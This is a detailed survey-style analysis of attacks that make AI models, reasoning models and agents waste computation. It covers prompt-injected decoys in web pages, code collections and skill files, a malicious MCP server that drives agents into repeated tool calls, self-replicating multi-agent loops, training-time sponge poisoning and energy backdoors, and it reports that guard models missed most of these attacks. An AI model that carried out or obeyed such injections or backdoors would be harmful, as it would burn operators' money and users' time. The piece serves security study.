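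Miao and colleagues also built a version that doesn't use the model's weights. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the prefixes it has tried and uses the fit to choose the next prefix. It raised R1-7b's average output to 7,847 tokens, an 18.5-fold increase. Scoring a prefix still requires the probabilities of particular output tokens, which some commercial services do not reveal.

### Images

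Vision-language models take a picture and a text prompt as input. Verbose Images (2024) uses gradients to alter the picture so that the model describes it at great length. Gu and colleagues report that the altered pictures made outputs 7.87 and 8.56 times as long on two collections of photographs, averaged over four models.

*LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which presents a competing method, includes a new test of Verbose Images on the model InstructBLIP. The average output grew from 86 to 332 tokens (a factor of 3.9) on one of the collections and from 73 to 452 (a factor of 6.2) on the other. Energy use grew by factors of 2.9 and 4.5. Random noise barely changed the length, so the effect comes from the optimisation.

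Attacks are less effective without access to the model's weights. VLMInferSlow uses only the model's responses to estimate which input changes will lengthen the output, and at best it made the output about 2.3 times as long.

*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that altering the picture and the prompt together made the model BLIP-2 write more than altering either alone. Repetition is not the only effective way to keep a model writing, since few of the long outputs contained an obvious loop, defined as a block of at least 16 tokens that appears three times or one of at least 32 that appears twice.

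### Video

Video models process only some of the frames and merge much of what they extract from them, so faint changes tend to be lost. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore pastes a visible patch into the corner of every frame. The patch is computed once, using the model's weights, and can then be added to any video. It steers the model towards a repetitive text and makes it less likely to start with "yes" or "no", or to stop early.

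The tests covered three small open models and limited output to 512 tokens. Many of the questions, such as whether a driver should take over the steering, had one-word answers. On one set of driving videos, Video-LLaVA's average output rose from 2 tokens to 411, a factor of 206.

In one test on the model Qwen3-VL, the term that suppresses the ending added little to the full objective. The full objective produced 173 tokens, and removing this term reduced the output only to 169. Removing the penalty on an immediate short answer instead reduced it to 135, and removing both reduced it to 58. The two terms partly overlap because the penalty on short answers also covers an immediate end-of-sequence token.

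Some of the paper's summary figures are misleading. Tang and colleagues say that latency grew more than 15-fold, but in the measurements behind this figure it rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, an increase of about 15 seconds and a factor of 97. For output length, they seem to average the ratios for individual videos, which gives great weight to videos with very short normal answers. They list a ratio of 67 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, although its average output rose from 28 to 334 tokens, a factor of about 12. They list a ratio of 5 for random noise, which added only three tokens on average.

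The patches work best on videos like those used to make them. With a patch made from driving videos, the model wrote 487 tokens on a different collection of driving videos. On general videos it wrote 63, fewer than the 89 it normally writes.

### A benchmark for attackers who can only send prompts

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to find prompts that make a victim model produce long outputs. Neither method uses the victim's weights. The simpler one, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven English words. The other, RL-GOAL, trains a small network by trial and error to generate prefixes of up to 64 tokens, and rewards it when the victim's output is long.

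EOGen worked well on only one of the three models tested, Phi-3, where its prompts produced outputs more than 2.5 times as long as those from random words. Its advantage was slight on Llama-2-7B and absent on a DeepSeek coding model.

Manu and colleagues trained RL-GOAL on Llama-2-7B and tested it on that model and three others, 1,000 times each, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They report an over-generation factor, which is the length of the output divided by the model's context window (the amount of text the model is designed to handle). Unlike an amplification factor, it doesn't compare the output with normal outputs. The table gives both factors.

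| Model | Normal output | Attacked output | Over-generation factor | Amplification factor | Outputs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 2.70 | 4.1 | 46% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 2.04 | 5.6 | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.52 | 1.9 | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 0.50 | 5.6 | 0% |

Llama-2-13B-chat wrote the fewest tokens under attack, and in that sense it is comparatively robust, as Manu and colleagues say. But its output grew by the same factor as Llama-2-7B's and by a larger factor than Phi-3's, so an operator who plans for its normal use would still face more than five times the expected output.

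### Documents that lengthen other people's answers

Many applications search a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and add them to the prompt. In RA-ICA, the attacker plants documents that are relevant enough for the search to find and make the model answer at length. Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised token use by up to 13.1 times and succeeded in over 90% of cases, while the answers stayed correct. They also report that success depends on which documents the operator accepts and how the search ranks them.

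Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAINCODE*, attack assistants that complete a programmer's unfinished code with the help of examples from a code collection. The attacker publishes a tampered collection and waits for people to download it. Making each tampered example takes three steps:

1. Ask a language model to write unfinished code for which the example would be useful, as a stand-in for the victim's real request.
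2. Insert a short string of tokens into the example, in a place where it does not affect how the code runs, such as a comment.
3. Repeatedly replace tokens in the string to make the end-of-sequence token less likely, while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they would be with the clean example.

The last condition keeps the completed code working. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the assistant completes the requested function and then adds more functions that never run. Between 95% and 99% of the attacked code still worked, so a programmer who only runs the tests wouldn't notice anything wrong.

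The outputs were 3 to 10 times as long, but latency rose by at most 85% and energy by at most 49%. If the output tripled in the runs where latency rose by 85%, generating tokens would have taken about 43% of the time without the attack. The rest would be work that does not depend on output length, such as processing the retrieved code.

Wang and colleagues computed their strings with the weights of open models. They say the attack also works on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

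### How the output limit shapes the reported factors

The calculation that gave a maximum factor of about 20 for a 200-token answer applies to all of these attacks. The table compares the maximum factor with the measured one for some of the experiments. The Engorgio lengths include its 32-token prompt.

| Attack and model | Normal output | Output limit | Highest possible factor | Measured factor |
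|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio, LLaMA-2-7B | 819 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 232 | 1,024 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 314 | 4,096 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| RL-GOAL, Phi-3 | 2,687 | 16,384 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Chatter Attack, R1-7b | 424 | 16,384 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| VidDoS, Video-LLaVA | 2 | 512 | 256 | 206 |

Engorgio pushed LLaMA-2-7B to its output limit in every run, but it increased output length by a factor of only 1.25 because the model writes 819 tokens even without the attack. VidDoS has by far the largest factor because the normal answer is one word. With a limit of 16 tokens, which is plenty for "yes" or "no", the same patch could have increased output length by a factor of at most 8.

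Dong and colleagues' headline figure of 13 times comes from Samantha with an output limit of 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the same method gave about 4 times. As Gu and colleagues point out, when an attack reaches the limit, the factor mostly reflects how the operator configured the system. The share of outputs that reach the limit better measures the attack's strength, and the number of extra tokens better measures the extra resources it uses.

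The maximum applies only to output tokens. Latency can grow by a larger factor, because later rounds tend to take longer and requests may have to wait for one another.

### Tests on commercial models

The results for Engorgio, RL-GOAL and VidDoS all come from open models with at most 30 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 or 2024. Manu and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for larger models or longer context windows.

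Gu and colleagues report that LoopLLM's prompts transferred to commercial models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a rate about 40% higher than those of earlier methods.

Miao and colleagues sent prefixes computed on small open models to two commercial services. OpenAI's o3 wrote 1.9 to 2.7 times as much as usual. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1.2 times as much on the school problems and 1.4 times as much on another collection. The 95% confidence intervals for the school problems overlap, so the 1.2-fold increase could be partly due to chance. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

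Their most recent target was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which they attacked through its public interface without using its weights.

| Task | Normal output | Attacked output | Factor | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
| Paid professional work | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 | 3,815 |
| Expert-level academic questions | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
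| Computing tasks in a terminal | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |

This is the best evidence that attacks that lengthen outputs still work against a large, recent model. The factor is highest for the school problems, whose normal answers are short, but the attack added more than three times as many tokens on the terminal tasks.

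## Making reasoning models and agents do needless work

The number of reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers isn't fixed in advance, and may range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Many services hide these tokens, so users are less likely to notice a slowdown caused by extra reasoning than one caused by a longer visible answer. In one set of tests for *OverThink*, Kumar and colleagues found that an attack increased the reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1 generated per question from about 570 to 7,150, while the visible answer stayed at about 70 tokens.

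### Decoy problems in the text a model reads

OverThink puts decoy problems in outside text that an application consults, such as the web pages a chatbot searches or the repositories a coding agent reads. The attacker can develop a decoy just by querying the victim's model or a similar one.

Who pays for the needless work depends on how the application charges. Users of a free or flat-rate chatbot pay nothing extra, though they wait longer. The company that runs the chatbot pays the model's provider for every reasoning token, or pays for the computing if it owns the model. A programmer whose coding agent runs on a metered account pays directly.

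Decoy problems that people find hard do not always make models reason longest. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because each failed check sends them back to an earlier step. Most of their tests used Markov decision processes, in which the solver works out the value of different moves in a small environment where outcomes depend partly on chance.

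They then improved the decoys by trial and error. A language model read a few of the best decoys so far and wrote new variants. Because the length of the reasoning varies from run to run, the researchers ran each variant several times before choosing the best ones to keep.

The model also worked on the decoy problem more often when some trivial detail of its answer depended on the solution. When the inserted text only told it to solve the problem and hide the result, it tended to ignore the instruction.

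An attacker can insert a decoy in two ways. A context-agnostic decoy is a fixed text that the attacker can paste into any page. A context-aware decoy is tied to the subject of one page, so a filter that removes it may also remove facts the user needs. Writing a context-aware decoy takes more work and is mainly worthwhile for pages that many people's questions lead to.

The context-aware version was also stronger in a test on 50 questions from FreshQA, a collection of factual questions. GPT-5 normally used about 560 reasoning tokens. The basic context-agnostic decoy raised this to 3,600 and the basic context-aware one to 13,600. The optimised versions raised it to 11,900 and 15,500 respectively. Kumar and colleagues' averages for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 contradict their statement that context-agnostic decoys cause the larger increase.

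They tested the context-agnostic version, which takes less effort, on nine models. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens under attack on FreshQA and SQuAD, whose questions come with short Wikipedia passages.

| Model | FreshQA, attacked | Factor | SQuAD, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 | 13 | 7,440 | 46 |
| o3-mini | 2,180 | 4 | 4,900 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 3,680 | 9 | 3,310 | 36 |
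| GPT-5 | 3,610 | 6 | 2,940 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 | 6 | 4,450 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 | 13 | 6,120 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 | 5 | 2,870 | 20 |
| Grok | 10,590 | 11 | 11,730 | 27 |
| Mistral | 3,600 | 3 | 3,490 | 13 |

The factor of 46 is so high mostly because o1 normally does little reasoning on SQuAD questions. The researchers also tested three kinds of multi-step puzzle, and on all five sets of questions o1 generated between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack. Without the attack it generated between 160 and 1,300, so the factor ranged from 46 down to 6. The decoy therefore adds roughly the same amount of work whether the question is easy or hard.

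The answers mostly stayed correct. On FreshQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than five percentage points. On SQuAD, the largest drop was Grok's, from 100% to 90%. On one of the puzzle sets, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, or seven questions out of 50.

Decoys can also work on models other than the one they were developed on. Decoys optimised on o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than the 10.5 from decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Those optimised on the smaller o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9. Pictures with irrelevant additions, such as labels in another language, had a weaker effect, with factors of 1.5 to 2.7 on three models.

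In a 2026 revision of the paper, Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under the same attack, Anthropic's Fable 5 generated 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. They also cite the rise from o3-mini to GPT-5 on FreshQA. But on SQuAD, GPT-5 generated fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini did.

The revision also covers coding agents. The researchers put decoys in README files, program code and skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). All the finished programs still passed their tests. Poisoned skill files had the strongest effect, multiplying reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode running the model Kimi K2.6, 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 in Claude Code.

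Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three agents, but this depends on which tokens one counts. With a poisoned skill file, Claude Code's output tokens grew 4.2-fold, from 2,495 to 10,545, while Codex's grew 3.7-fold. Much of the added work was outside the reasoning, because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys.

### A model trained to write long puzzles

An attacker with an account can also directly send questions that take a lot of computation to answer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible.

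Training of this kind normally rewards the puzzle-writer according to the length of the victim's answer, so it slows down as the puzzles improve. In the researchers' timings, one query took 23 seconds with a weak puzzle and 191 seconds with a strong one. They instead predicted the length. A substitute model reads the puzzle once, and a small network uses that model's internal values to estimate how long the reasoning would be. Each estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the true lengths on the substitute model's training puzzles. The correlation was 0.56 on a different model, which is still enough to identify which of two puzzles would cause longer reasoning about 71% of the time.

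A second reward encouraged variety. Without it, the puzzle-writer produced nearly the same puzzle every time, and an operator could save some work on repeated prompts by reusing stored results.

Liu and colleagues trained three versions of a puzzle-writing model, with puzzles limited to 128, 256 and 512 tokens. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 256-token version was the most effective, and the tested models produced an average of 18,759 tokens in response to its puzzles.

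| Prompts | Average output, all ten models | Average output, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 1,232 |
| Everyday reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 1,505 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 2,222 |
| Puzzles from an untrained model | 13,904 | 6,400 |
| ReasoningBomb, 256-token version | 18,759 | 6,783 |

According to the abstract, the attack produces 6 to 7 times as many tokens as normal queries. This matches a comparison with the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench. The factor is 16 for SimpleQA alone and 4.4 for SimpleBench alone. Competition mathematics problems are also legitimate questions, and the attack produces only 1.6 times as many tokens as they do.

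Most of the effect doesn't require special training. To make puzzles without it, the researchers asked a small public model for short problems that would keep a language model thinking. Training raised the average output by 35%, but by only 6% on GPT-5.

### Why 286.7 is not an amplification factor

The abstract also gives an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt. The 128-token version's puzzles averaged about 60 tokens and produced 17,096 tokens of output.

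An amplification factor compares an attacked request with a normal one, whereas this ratio compares the output and input tokens of the same request. Ordinary questions also have high ratios. A SimpleQA question with 32 tokens produces 1,158 output tokens, a ratio of 36. The ratio also rises when the prompt gets shorter, even if the victim does no more work. If the attacker expressed the same puzzles in 30 tokens, the ratio would double to about 570.

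The ratio measures how much work the attacker gets for each token sent, which could matter if something limits how much text they can send. But reading a short prompt costs so little that the operator would hardly notice the difference between 60 tokens and 180. To judge the operator's costs, it is more useful to compare the 17,096 tokens with the number that a normal request produces, which makes the factor about 15 if the normal request comes from SimpleQA.

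### What the detectors looked for

Liu and colleagues tested whether three filters would catch their ReasoningBomb puzzles. One measured perplexity and rejected prompts that were harder to predict than any of the normal questions. In another, GPT-4o read the prompt and judged whether it was an attempt to waste computation. In the third, GPT-4o made the same judgement about the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together, the filters flagged 1.6% of the puzzles. The two filters that examined prompts caught every prompt from Engorgio, whose optimised strings look like gibberish.

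This shows that filters for strange text do not catch well-written puzzles, but it is weaker evidence against detection in general. The instructions to GPT-4o listed puzzles and complex reasoning as normal requests, and the attack consists of puzzles. The response filter checked only about a tenth of the average response, which was nearly 20,000 tokens long, and the early part of a long solution may look sensible. The tests used one victim model and the 512-token version. Puzzles from the untrained model evaded the filters just as well, so the evasion comes from the ordinary language rather than the training.

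A more basic difficulty is that a hard puzzle from a paying customer may be legitimate. A filter can detect that a question will take a long time to answer, but it can't easily determine whether the customer wants the answer.

Attackers can also slow safety filters built on reasoning models. Gu and colleagues list guardrails among the shared components that attackers can make more expensive to run.

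### Scrambled questions and broken ones

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra work in the question itself. It replaces some of the letters with numerical codes and tells the model how to decode them. The model has to decode the question before it can answer, so it can't skip this work as it might skip an unrelated decoy.

On a set of programming problems, the attack made OpenAI's o3 generate 1,928 tokens instead of 757, a factor of 2.5, while its accuracy stayed at about 98%. Across four models and four sets of problems, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 3.7. It was lowest on competition mathematics, where the models already reason at length. Zhu and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the answers stay correct, but the codes are visible in the prompt. A short program could probably decode them before the prompt reaches the model.

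Zhu and colleagues also tested OverThink's context-agnostic decoy, with mixed results. On the programming problems, o3 apparently ignored it and generated 787 tokens. On a harder set, the decoy tripled the output of the open model QwQ-32B but cut its accuracy from 67% to 15%. Zhu and colleagues emphasise these two failures. But on the first set, the decoy increased o3-mini's output 11-fold without lowering its accuracy, compared with 3.7-fold for their own method.

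Other groups' comparisons are similarly inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning on FreshQA only from 920 to 1,100 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that OverThink's decoy produced more tokens than their own 256-token puzzles on MiniMax-M2 and GPT-5, but far fewer on most of the other models. The setting probably explains much of this inconsistency. A puzzle works when it is the question, but a model answering a different question can ignore the puzzle unless given a reason to solve it. Each group also tested its own attack in the setting it was designed for.

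Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, used problems that have no proper answer. Earlier researchers had noticed that reasoning models often go in circles when a problem lacks a necessary fact, instead of pointing out that it is missing. Wang and colleagues automated the search for such problems with a genetic algorithm that works at two levels. It splits mathematical word problems into premises and a final question. Then it either swaps whole questions between problems or moves, deletes and adds single premises. The score of a problem is

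score = α · length + (1 − α) · number of hesitation words

Hesitation words signal doubt or a change of mind. The algorithm rescales output length and the hesitation-word count to make them comparable, and α sets their relative weight. In one test, scoring by length alone found problems that led the model to produce an average of 6,258 tokens, while an α of 0.7 raised the average to 18,315. Counting hesitation words seems to guide the search towards problems that keep the model reconsidering, rather than ones that only make it wordy.

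The search needs only about 60 queries and no knowledge of the weights. On a collection of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's longest response grew from 467 to 12,206 tokens, which is the paper's headline factor of 26.1. The average grew by a similar factor, from 355 to 8,817 tokens. Problems with a premise removed by hand already produced an average of 4,323 tokens, so the search roughly doubled that length.

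Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less affected on easier problems, where its average output rose from 455 to 594 tokens on one set and from 530 to 987 on another. A model that detects a broken problem can report the flaw and stop, so this weakness is easier to fix than slowdowns caused by problems that really do require long reasoning.

### Agents that keep calling a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, to work on a task. In each round, the model writes a request to a tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The rounds continue until the model gives a final answer. An attacker can therefore slow an agent by adding rounds as well as by adding tokens to each round.

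Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a tool server to describe what it offers in ordinary text that the model reads. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls such a server. They edited only the descriptions and the messages that the server sends back, leaving the tool's name, function and final result unchanged.

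The altered descriptions present the job as a procedure with several numbered steps and require long, meaningless filler with every call. After each call, the server reports progress and requests the next step. If the model shortens the filler, the server requests the same step again. After the last step, the server returns the real result, and the agent answers the user as usual.

The researchers improved the wording with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries small edits, spends more effort on promising ones, and occasionally explores others. On the model Qwen-3-32B, a version written by hand produced 37,425 tokens per task, but the attack and the task both succeeded in only 51% of cases. The search raised these figures to 65,273 tokens and 81%.

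They tested six models on two collections of tasks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the average output exceeded 60,000 tokens.

| Model and task collection | Normal output | Attacked output | Factor | Success, normal | Success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 84% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen-3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 95% | 81% |
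| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90% | 84% |

The success rate under attack counts only cases in which the agent also made the long series of calls. The agent may have completed some of the other tasks without those calls, so the harm to the user's task could be smaller than these figures indicate.

Zhou and colleagues describe the factor of 658 as an increase in cost, but it measures only the increase in output tokens. Mistral Large generated fewer output tokens under attack than the other models in the table.

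Zhou and colleagues gave two safety models, Qwen-Guard and Llama Guard, the full record of each task, and the models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Safety models mainly check for harmful content, and a long list of filler contains none. Both models often flagged OverThink's decoys, but Kumar and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed them. The results may differ because Llama Guard screened the prompt in Kumar and colleagues' test and the whole interaction in Zhou and colleagues' test.

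The tests used a simulated agent with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. In practice, the attacker would first have to persuade somebody to connect the agent to the altered server. At 50 tokens per second, 81,830 tokens take about 27 minutes, so some users may lose patience and stop the agent early. The attack is better suited to agents that work unattended.

Luo, Dai and colleagues argue in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* that agents lack comprehensive controls on the resources they use, which leaves them open to abuse through tasks that seem ordinary, such as downloading and summarising files.

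### Why a limit on each reply does not help

Operators usually set an output limit for each request to the model, and an agent makes a new request after every tool call. If M is the limit and n the number of requests, then

greatest total output = n · M

Zhou and colleagues set M to 16,384. With six replies, the maximum is 98,304, and no single reply breaks the rule.

Lowering M doesn't solve the problem if the server can request more steps. With a limit of 4,096, an attacker would need about 20 calls instead of six to reach 80,000 tokens. The operator has to limit the whole task, through a total budget or a maximum number of calls. Zhou and colleagues found that such limits cap the cost, but that the attack tends to use up all that they allow.

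### The bill for one task

The extra calls also give the agent more input to process, because every request contains the conversation so far, including the agent's own earlier filler.

Kumar and colleagues list prices of \$60 per million tokens read and \$270 per million generated for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models. Suppose a model at these prices behaves like Llama-3.3-70B in the table. Assume the instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens, each tool result adds 200, and the final answer has 230.

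In a normal task, the model writes one call of 30 tokens and then the answer. It reads 2,000 tokens the first time and 2,230 the second. In the attacked task, it writes six calls of 13,600 tokens each and then the same answer. Each call and its result add 13,800 tokens to the conversation, so over seven requests the model reads

7 × 2,000 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) × 13,800 = 303,800 tokens

| | Normal task | With the extra calls |
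|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 260 | 81,830 |
| Tokens read | 4,230 | 303,800 |
| Cost of generating | \$0.07 | \$22.09 |
| Cost of reading | \$0.25 | \$18.23 |
| Total | \$0.32 | \$40.32 |

The output grows 315-fold, but the bill grows only about 124-fold because most of the normal cost comes from reading, which grows 72-fold. Many providers charge less for reading recently processed text, which would reduce the \$18.23.

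A stricter limit on the length of each reply could increase the bill. If the attacker spread the same output over 20 shorter calls, the model would read about 941,000 tokens, and the total cost would rise to about \$79.

With a cheaper model, the amounts are smaller, but the attack still multiplies the cost by the same factor. At the \$50 per million generated tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, the output alone would cost 1.3 cents normally and \$4.09 under attack. At GPT-5's \$10, it would cost about a quarter of a cent normally and 82 cents under attack.

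### Agents that trigger one another

In systems with several agents, one agent's output is often another's input. An attacker can exploit this with a message that causes its recipient to send a similar message onward. *Mobius Injection* describes such an attack, in which one self-triggering message from the attacker traps a network of agents in an endless loop. It calls the result an agent-borne distributed denial of service because the agents themselves generate the load.

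A simple model shows when such a loop dies out. Let r be the average number of further messages that each message causes. If r is below 1, one message from the attacker leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

messages. That is 2 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, the exchange continues at a steady rate until something stops it, and if r is above 1, it grows. An agent that forwards a message to two others, both of which comply, has an r of 2. After ten rounds of this, the latest round alone contains 1,024 messages. Agents that ignore or misread some of the messages lower r, so an attack of this kind depends on how reliably they comply.

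The Contagious Recursive Blocking Attack (CORBA) used the same idea before Mobius Injection. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes how CORBA can spread from agent to agent through instructions that look harmless, however the agents are connected.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tests a "telephone loop", in which one malicious website collects information about how an agent delegates work and a second site uses it to make two agents delegate to each other in a loop. Neither site's behavior looks suspicious on its own. The attack can't affect a single agent, because it has no other agent to delegate to.

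The telephone loop ends quickly, however. The researchers counted an attempt as successful when CrewAI, the software that ran the agents, reported an error caused by the circular delegation. The task crashes, so the user gets no result, but the spending also stops. Agents can also get into loops by accident, and a loop that never produces an error may cost the agents' owner more than one that does.

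## Slowdowns planted in training data or model weights

An attacker who can tamper with a model doesn't need to craft inputs for it. The tampered model does extra work on ordinary photographs or questions until someone repairs or replaces it. Gu and colleagues point out that input filters therefore find nothing unusual. However, the attacker needs access to the training process, the stored weights or the hardware that holds them.

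Some of these attacks slow the model on every input. Others are backdoors, which let it run normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a phrase or a faint pattern.

### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning trains an image classifier to produce fewer zeros, so that a chip that skips zeros saves less energy. Cinà and colleagues imagine a customer who can't afford to train a model and hires another company to do it. The customer checks the finished model's accuracy but doesn't see that the company has changed the training procedure.

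Normal training adjusts the weights to make the error as small as possible. Sponge poisoning instead minimises

error on all training images − λ · E on the chosen images

where E estimates the number of non-zero activations and λ sets how much the attacker cares about energy relative to accuracy. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when more activations are non-zero. The attacker applies the extra term to only 5% to 15% of the training images. This also covers federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and an attacker may control only a few of the updates.

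The table gives results for the strongest setting, with 15% of the images. Energy is shown as a share of what the simulated chip would use without zero-skipping.

| Images | Network | Energy, normal | Energy, poisoned | Factor | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 74.9% | 92.2% | 1.23 | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | VGG-16 | 68.9% | 89.4% | 1.30 | 88.0% | 87.9% |
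| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 96.7% | 1.26 | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 70.8% | 95.6% | 1.35 | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Celebrity faces | ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 1.45 | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Celebrity faces | VGG-16 | 62.7% | 98.4% | 1.57 | 77.1% | 79.7% |

For VGG-16 on faces, the factor could not have exceeded 1/0.627, or about 1.59, so the attack removed nearly all of the saving. Sponge images undid at most about a fifth of it. Training can change the weights, which are fixed for a sponge image, until almost any image produces non-zero values.

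Accuracy rose on the face images and fell by less than two percentage points in the other tests. Cinà and colleagues suspect that using more neurons at lower strength helps the network learn. Controlling 5% of the images instead of 15% lowered the highest factor only from 1.57 to 1.56.

The formula for E matters more. When the researchers used the total size of the activations, as in the search for sponge images, energy use barely rose and often fell, because training mostly enlarged values that were already non-zero. VGG-16's accuracy on the face images also dropped from 77% to as low as 19%.

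These results come from the simulator built for sponge examples. The simulator can't estimate time, so the results don't show how much slower a poisoned model would be. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) uses the same training algorithm on models meant to run on users' devices.

### The cost of repair

The customer could set a limit on the model's energy use, but the attacker can lower λ to comply. The customer would also struggle to choose the limit, because normal energy use ranged from 63% to 77% in the table, and nobody knows what is normal for a new task without training a clean model first.

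Cinà and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by training them further with the sign of the energy term reversed. This cut the energy use of VGG-16 on faces from 98% to 56%, below the clean model's, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On traffic signs, the same network's energy use fell only from 96% to 91%, and its accuracy dropped three points. The repair took about as much computing as training a new model, and shorter repairs left higher energy use or lower accuracy. The researchers therefore advise discarding the model. Doing so is expensive for a customer who couldn't afford to train one, though the customer could hire a different company.

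### Editing a finished model

SkipSponge, by te Lintelo and colleagues, changes the biases of a trained model without any further training. Biases are constants that the network adds to its intermediate values. Suppose three values are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 just before ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. Raising the bias by 0.2 makes them −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so ReLU produces one zero instead of two.

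Gu and colleagues report that SkipSponge increased energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, depending on the model and dataset. Sponge poisoning achieved much larger increases, but a SkipSponge attacker needs less than 1% of the training data. SkipSponge also changes the model's weights and activations far less, so it is harder to spot by comparing the model with a normal one.

### Poisoned early exits

Early exits often save more than zero-skipping does, so an attacker has more to gain by preventing them. Gu and colleagues describe a version of sponge poisoning that stops early-exit networks from exiting early and also makes each layer use more energy. These effects multiply, so if a network normally does 42.5% of its full computation, and poisoning makes it run every layer at 1.3 times the usual energy, its total energy use grows by a factor of about 3.1.

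Most of these attacks require more than adding bad examples to a dataset. In their survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues classify sponge poisoning, SkipSponge and one of the two early-exit attacks they list as needing full control of training. Only EfficFrog, the other early-exit attack, can work with partial control. Sponge poisoning involves few images, but the attacker must still change the formula that training minimises. Cinà and colleagues leave open whether someone who can only contribute images could achieve the same result.

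### Backdoors that waste energy

A model that always uses too much energy may attract attention. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, tried to confine the effect to images with a trigger, a gradual change in brightness laid over the picture. They added it to fewer than 5% of the training images and trained the network in two phases:

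1. The network learns to put images with the trigger in an extra class of their own, and to produce more non-zero activations for them. This teaches it to tell the two kinds of image apart.
2. The researchers remove the extra class, restore the correct labels and continue training, so that the network classifies images with the trigger correctly but still spends more energy on them.

The table gives energy use on a simulated chip, again as a share of the energy without zero-skipping, followed by accuracy.

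| Network and images | Normal network | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% / 94.5% | 86.3% / 94.4% | 87.3% / 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.8% / 72.9% | 87.8% / 68.0% | 89.0% / 66.1% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 81.4% / 94.4% | 82.0% / 93.2% | 83.1% / 92.0% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.7% / 72.7% | 82.3% / 69.4% | 83.2% / 60.7% |

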